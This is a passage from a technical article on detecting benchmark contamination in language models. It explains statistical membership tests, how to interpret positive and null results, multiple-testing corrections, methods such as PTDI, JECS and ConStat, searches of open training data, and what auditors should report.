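The clean results are reassuring, but the reported percentages are consistent with only about 200 questions from GSM1K, compared with 500 to 700 from the other sets. With so few questions, a small difference in difficulty between originals and twins could have gone unnoticed. The models did equally well on both versions when they were free to reason, which shows that the problems are equally hard to solve in writing, but an original with rounder numbers might still be easier to answer immediately, without written steps.

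In a second experiment with a stronger control, Lan and colleagues split Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, in half. They trained Qwen2.5-Math on reworded versions of one half, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. They did the same for Qwen3-8B with questions from physics, chemistry, business and finance. The confidence was close to 1 for the halves used in training and between 0.50 and 0.64 for the others. So the probe still detected the leak after both training stages, and it distinguished leaked questions from unseen ones of the same kind. CoDeC could not make this distinction, and the likelihood scores could barely make it on strong reasoners.

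The highest value on an unseen half, 0.638, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.085, which would be a false positive at a cut-off of 0.1. An auditor who can choose among four measurements also has four chances of a false positive, and so should choose one measurement before the audit.

The probe works in fewer cases than a likelihood test. The question must contain numbers that can be changed without altering the solution method, which is true of GSM8K but not most of GPQA. The model must also have learned a direct link from the question to its answer, so the probe would miss a model that trained on a question without retaining the answer. McNemar's test needs at least five pairs in which the model gets only the original right to reach a p-value below 0.05, even if there are none in which it gets only the altered version right. The 30 problems of one AIME may not supply five such pairs even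 if they leaked, because the answers are nearly impossible to guess without any working. The two probability measurements suit AIME better because they can detect a partly remembered answer that the model does not produce.

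## What a positive or a null result is worth as evidence

A positive result should raise an auditor's estimate of how likely contamination is, and a null result should lower it. How much the estimate changes depends on the test's power and false-positive rate. The final estimate also depends on how likely the auditor thought contamination was before the test.

### From a verdict to a probability

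Suppose auditors test 1,000 model-benchmark pairs, of which 200 are contaminated, so the prior probability of contamination is 20 percent. With a power of 80 percent, the test flags 160 of the contaminated pairs. With a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it also flags 40 of the 800 clean ones. So 160 of the 200 positive results are correct, and a positive result raises the probability of contamination from 20 to 80 percent.

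If a mismatched reference set raises the false-positive rate to 30 percent, the test flags 240 clean pairs. Only 160 of the 400 positive results (40 percent) are then correct. The auditor may see the same p-value in both cases.

At the same 5 percent false-positive rate, a test with 80 percent power misses 40 contaminated pairs and clears 760 clean ones, so the probability of contamination after a null result is 40/800, or 5 percent. At 20 percent power, the test misses 160 contaminated pairs, and the probability is 160/920, or about 17 percent, which is only slightly below the 20 percent assumed before the test.

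The same arithmetic works with error rates from real audits. The last row of this table uses those of dataset inference in the audit of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues:

| Situation | Power | False-positive rate | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reference set | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Mismatched reference set | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
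| Too few questions | 20% | 5% | 50% | 17% |
| Dataset inference in the 25-model audit | 48% | 15% | 45% | 13% |

Low power weakens positive results too, because false alarms then make up a larger share of them. The last row mixes good reference sets with bad ones, so an auditor with a random split can expect to do better.

A different prior changes all these probabilities. With the matched reference set, a positive result gives 46 percent if the prior was 5 percent, and 94 percent if it was 50 percent. It is easier to separate the prior from the test by using odds, the probability of contamination divided by the probability of none:

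odds after a positive result = prior odds × power / false-positive rate

odds after a null result = prior odds × (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

A positive result from the matched test multiplies the odds that the model was trained on the questions by 16, whatever the prior. An auditor can publish that factor and let readers apply their own prior. If the auditor picked the model because of its suspiciously high score, that score is already part of the prior and shouldn't count again. Two positive results multiply the odds twice only if the tests' errors are independent, and they aren't when both tests use the same mismatched reference set.

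The 80 percent figure is also an average over all positive results, from borderline to very strong. Lan and colleagues' formula for Contamination Confidence gives the largest possible factor for a given p-value. At p = 0.05 the factor is at most 2.5, which raises a prior of 20 percent to at most 38 percent. At p = 0.001 it is at most 53, which raises the same prior to at most 93 percent.

The test's power, and therefore the value of a null result, depends on how much of the benchmark leaked. Suppose a complete leak and a small leak each have a prior probability of 10 percent, and the test detects a complete leak 95 percent of the time and a small one 10 percent of the time. After a null result, the probability of a complete leak falls to 0.6 percent, but the probability of a small one is still 10.5 percent. Summarizing that audit as "no evidence of contamination" would be misleading.

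### Testing many models and benchmarks

Researchers often test every model on a leaderboard against several benchmarks. With a p-value cut-off of 0.1, testing twenty model-benchmark pairs with no contamination produces two false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88 percent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. It limits the chance of any false alarm to 10 percent, but it misses many real leaks. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, to a level q that the auditor chooses. The auditor sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most r × q / m, and flags every result up to that rank.

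Suppose the lowest five of twenty p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.060, and the rest are above 0.1. With q = 0.1, the limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags three pairs, whereas Bonferroni flags one and an uncorrected cut-off of 0.1 flags five.

Neither correction repairs invalid p-values. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) bounds how much a mismatch between the suspect set and the reference set can raise error rates. Its guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping unseen documents between the two sets would not change the joint distribution of the scores. If the probability of any event differs by at most δ between the real distribution and an exchangeable one, each of the paper's limits on false positives and false discoveries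 rises by at most δ. A nominal rate of 5 percent could therefore reach 30 percent if δ is 0.25.

Even a small mismatch per question can produce a large δ, because δ covers all the scores together. In the earlier calculation, a mismatch of 0.1 standard deviations with 1,000 questions on each side produced a false-positive rate of 72 percent, which implies a δ of at least 0.67.

Multiple testing is also why an auditor shouldn't test each question separately and declare the benchmark contaminated if any question passes a Bonferroni cut-off. Niu and colleagues point out that weak evidence spread over many documents may leave no single p-value low enough. They instead use a permutation test to compare the two sets' whole score distributions. This test detects differences in spread as well as in the average, so a clean benchmark with an unusually wide range of difficulty could also give a positive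 result.

### Naming the leaked questions

After a positive result, the auditor may want a list of the leaked questions. Each question gets its own p-value from its rank among n reference questions:

p = (1 + number of reference questions that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 reference questions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. At q = 0.1, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could flag questions at that p-value on the 500-question MATH500 only if at least 50 questions shared it. With scores like those on Phi-2, where only about 3 percent of members passed a 1 percent false-positive threshold, the list of flagged questions would probably be empty even if all 500 had leaked. A pooled test would detect the same leak easily.

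*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PTDI, a method that makes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure less strict when much of the set has leaked. P-values of unseen questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of leaked questions are seldom close to 1, so PTDI estimates the unseen share from the density of p-values near 1. It then multiplies every p-value by that estimate before applying Benjamini–Hochberg. If only a tenth of the questions are unseen, PTDI can flag nearly the whole set as leaked, because even flagging every question would be wrong for only 10 percent of them.

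The guarantee holds as the number of candidates grows, provided the reference texts come from the same distribution as the unseen candidates. On WikiMIA with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, 4.9 percent of PTDI's identifications were false against a target of 5 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for an earlier method. But WikiMIA's members are older than its non-members, so PTDI's power there is a poor predictor of how many leaked questions it would find in a benchmark.

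### Removing questions for several models at once

To clean a benchmark, the auditor needs a different guarantee, that few of the remaining questions are contaminated. To compare several models fairly, the auditor also needs one set of questions that is clean for all of them. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) proposes Joint Envelope Conformal Selection (JECS) for this purpose. Here the null hypothesis for each question is that at least one model was trained on it, and the auditor keeps only the questions for which the data reject that hypothesis.

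1. Collect calibration questions that every audited model is known to have trained on.
2. For each model, compute a p-value for each candidate question. It is low if the question looks less familiar to the model than almost all the calibration questions do.
3. Take the highest of these p-values across the models. One model that finds the question familiar is then enough to keep the p-value high.
4. Rescale the result. The highest of several p-values is rarely low for a contaminated question, so using it directly would be needlessly strict. JECS estimates its distribution from the high values, which come mostly from contaminated questions.
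5. Apply a version of Benjamini–Hochberg, and keep the questions it selects.

As the number of candidates grows, the expected share of contaminated questions among those kept stays at or below the chosen level. Cleaning the benchmark separately for each model and keeping the questions on every list does not achieve this. In a simulation with four models and a target of 10 percent, 37 percent of the questions on all four lists were contaminated. If a question on each list has a 0.9 probability of being clean for that model, and the errors are independent, the probability that it is clean for all four is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Merging the lists raised the contaminated share to 76 percent, while JECS kept it at 4 percent.

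The guarantee depends on contaminated candidates scoring like the calibration questions. Liu and colleagues suggest taking calibration questions from official training splits, which many developers train on. But the training and test splits may differ in style or difficulty, as they seemed to in the audit of OLMo 2. The models may also have seen the training split many times and a leaked test question only once, so the leaked question would look clean by comparison. The method also assumes that a higher combined p-value is stronger evidence of contamination, and that the distribution of these p-values among contaminated questions has a convex shape. Targeted unlearning in some of the models could violate the convexity assumption. The guarantee does not cover paraphrased leaks.

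Valid error control can also leave almost no data for evaluation. In tests on 16 fine-tuned versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a 10 percent error target, JECS kept 45 percent of the clean texts in a collection of scientific papers with Min-K%++, compared with 9 percent without the rescaling. On WikiMIA, it kept less than 1 percent with any of the four scores tested. Easy questions also resemble familiar ones, so the remaining questions may be harder than the original benchmark.

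### Exposure is not the same as a higher score

A membership test, even when correct, does not show how much the leak raised the benchmark score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* measured this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. Average accuracy was 42.5 percent for the clean model and 53.3 percent for the contaminated one.

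The gain differed greatly between benchmarks. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 21.7 to 40.0 percent, but on AMC 2023 it was 77.5 percent for both models. That left room for improvement, since a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples reached 92.5 percent. AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, so a small gain could have gone undetected, but exposure did not guarantee a large one.

Training on related questions can also raise a model's score on test questions it has not seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, using chains of thought written by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66.0 percent to 87.9 percent on the half used in training and to 87.3 percent on the unseen half. On TrueDetective, a related benchmark,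 accuracy stayed near 28 percent.

A correct membership test would give a negative result for the unseen half, even though the model's score on that half had risen by 21 points. Whether that rise counts as inflation depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The model's score on TrueDetective stayed flat, which suggests that it had learned to solve MuSR rather than to reason better in general. But Olmo 3 was close to guessing on TrueDetective from the start, so an improvement might not have shown. The effect also varies by benchmark. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on one half raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and by only 2.4 on the other.

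In a more realistic experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 rewritten MuSR questions into 9,500 ordinary fine-tuning examples. After ten passes, all three models they tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the clean model getting worse during training.

### ConStat: testing for inflated performance

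*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect, so a model counts as contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its performance on a similar one would predict. The test needs only the model's answers.

1. Choose a reference benchmark. It can contain rephrased versions of the original questions, new questions of the same kind, or questions from another benchmark for the same task.
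2. Evaluate about 20 other models on both benchmarks, and fit a smooth curve that converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original.
3. Evaluate the suspect model on both, and subtract its expected score from its actual score.
4. Resample the questions and the comparison models many times to get a p-value.

In the paper's illustration, a model gets 60 percent on the reference benchmark. The curve converts this to an expected 37 percent on the original, but the model actually scores 72 percent, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Unlike in a membership test, the two benchmarks don't have to be equally hard, because the curve corrects for difficulty. But ConStat measures inflation relative to the comparison models, so it underestimates inflation that they share.

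Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions or rephrased versions of them. With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected 98 percent of the models, while the best membership score detected 71 percent. Its estimates of score inflation closely matched the actual gap between the leaked and unseen halves of the benchmark, with an R² of 0.94. Every model had trained on leaked material, so the test did not measure how often ConStat flags clean models. The comparison also put the membership scores at a disadvantage, because it used only their detection rate at 1 percent false positives, where the signal on Phi-2 was also weak.

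They then tested their comparison models against one another, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5 percent for each benchmark and type of reference. Mistral 7B scored an estimated 8 points too high on GSM8K. The original Phi-2's GSM8K score was not significantly inflated compared with its score on new questions of the same kind, but it appeared inflated by 39 points compared with its score on MathQA, another maths benchmark. The researchers suspect the answer format caused this gap, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and MathQA required an immediate choice. A large gap between scores on different benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

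The next table shows the results one would expect if both tests had high power, a matched reference set for the membership test and new questions of the same kind for ConStat:

| What happened | Membership test | ConStat |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the questions and remembers answers | positive | positive |
| The model trained on the questions but its score did not rise | positive | null |
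| The model trained on similar questions and improved on all questions of that kind | null | null, but positive against a different benchmark |
| The model trained on paraphrases and improved only on those questions | weak or null | positive |
| The developer picked the best of many models by their benchmark scores | null | positive |

The last case may be common. The top three 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard in May 2024 scored about 7 points too high on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues think selection from thousands of entries could be the cause, and no membership test would detect such selection.

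### Searching open training data

When a developer publishes the training data, an auditor can search it directly for the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pre-training data. They converted the texts and the benchmark questions into vectors, retrieved the closest matches, and had a language model judge whether solving the training example would be enough to solve the benchmark question.

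They found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in the reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers have since corrected the error. A likelihood test could easily have missed this leak, because Dai and colleagues found no trace of RLVR in the loss on reference solutions. A search of the training data shows which questions leaked and at which stage, even if the model's outputs carry no trace of them. But it can't show how much the leak raised the score, and Olmo 3 Instruct still solved only 37 percent of ZebraLogic.

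Copies with different wording are harder to find. The search found equivalents for all MBPP problems and for 76 percent of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. Standard text-matching filters, even combined, would have removed only 11 percent of the equivalent pairs for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

Multiple testing affects these searches too. The model that judged the matches accepted up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample, and a stronger model then rechecked the accepted pairs. If even 1 percent of non-duplicates survived both checks, a problem with 100 candidates and no real equivalent would have a 63 percent chance of appearing to have one. This could matter for the CodeForces figure, but it matters less for MBPP, where about 40 percent of the sampled matches counted as duplicates.

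A complete search for exact copies gives much stronger evidence than a membership test, whether or not it finds any. Zarzecki and colleagues likewise conclude that open records of training data are the most reliable basis for claims about a benchmark's integrity, and that statistical audits should complement them.

### What to report

Readers can judge the result of a membership test only if the auditor publishes these details along with the p-value:

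- The text scored: the question alone, the question with a published solution, or the model's own response, together with the scoring formula and any prompt or sampling settings.
- The training stage suspected, and whether the training loss at that stage is known to have covered the scored text.
- The number of questions in the collection and in the reference set, after grouping duplicates and repeated runs.
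- How the auditor drew both sets, and why the reference questions must be unseen.
- The blind baseline's AUROC with its confidence interval and, if possible, the result of the same test on a model that cannot have trained on the benchmark.
- The smallest exposed fraction that the test would detect with 80 percent power, with the efficacy behind it and the source of that estimate, or a range of values if the auditor could not measure efficacy.
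- The number of tests run, including every model, benchmark, score and subset that the auditor tried and left out, and the correction applied.
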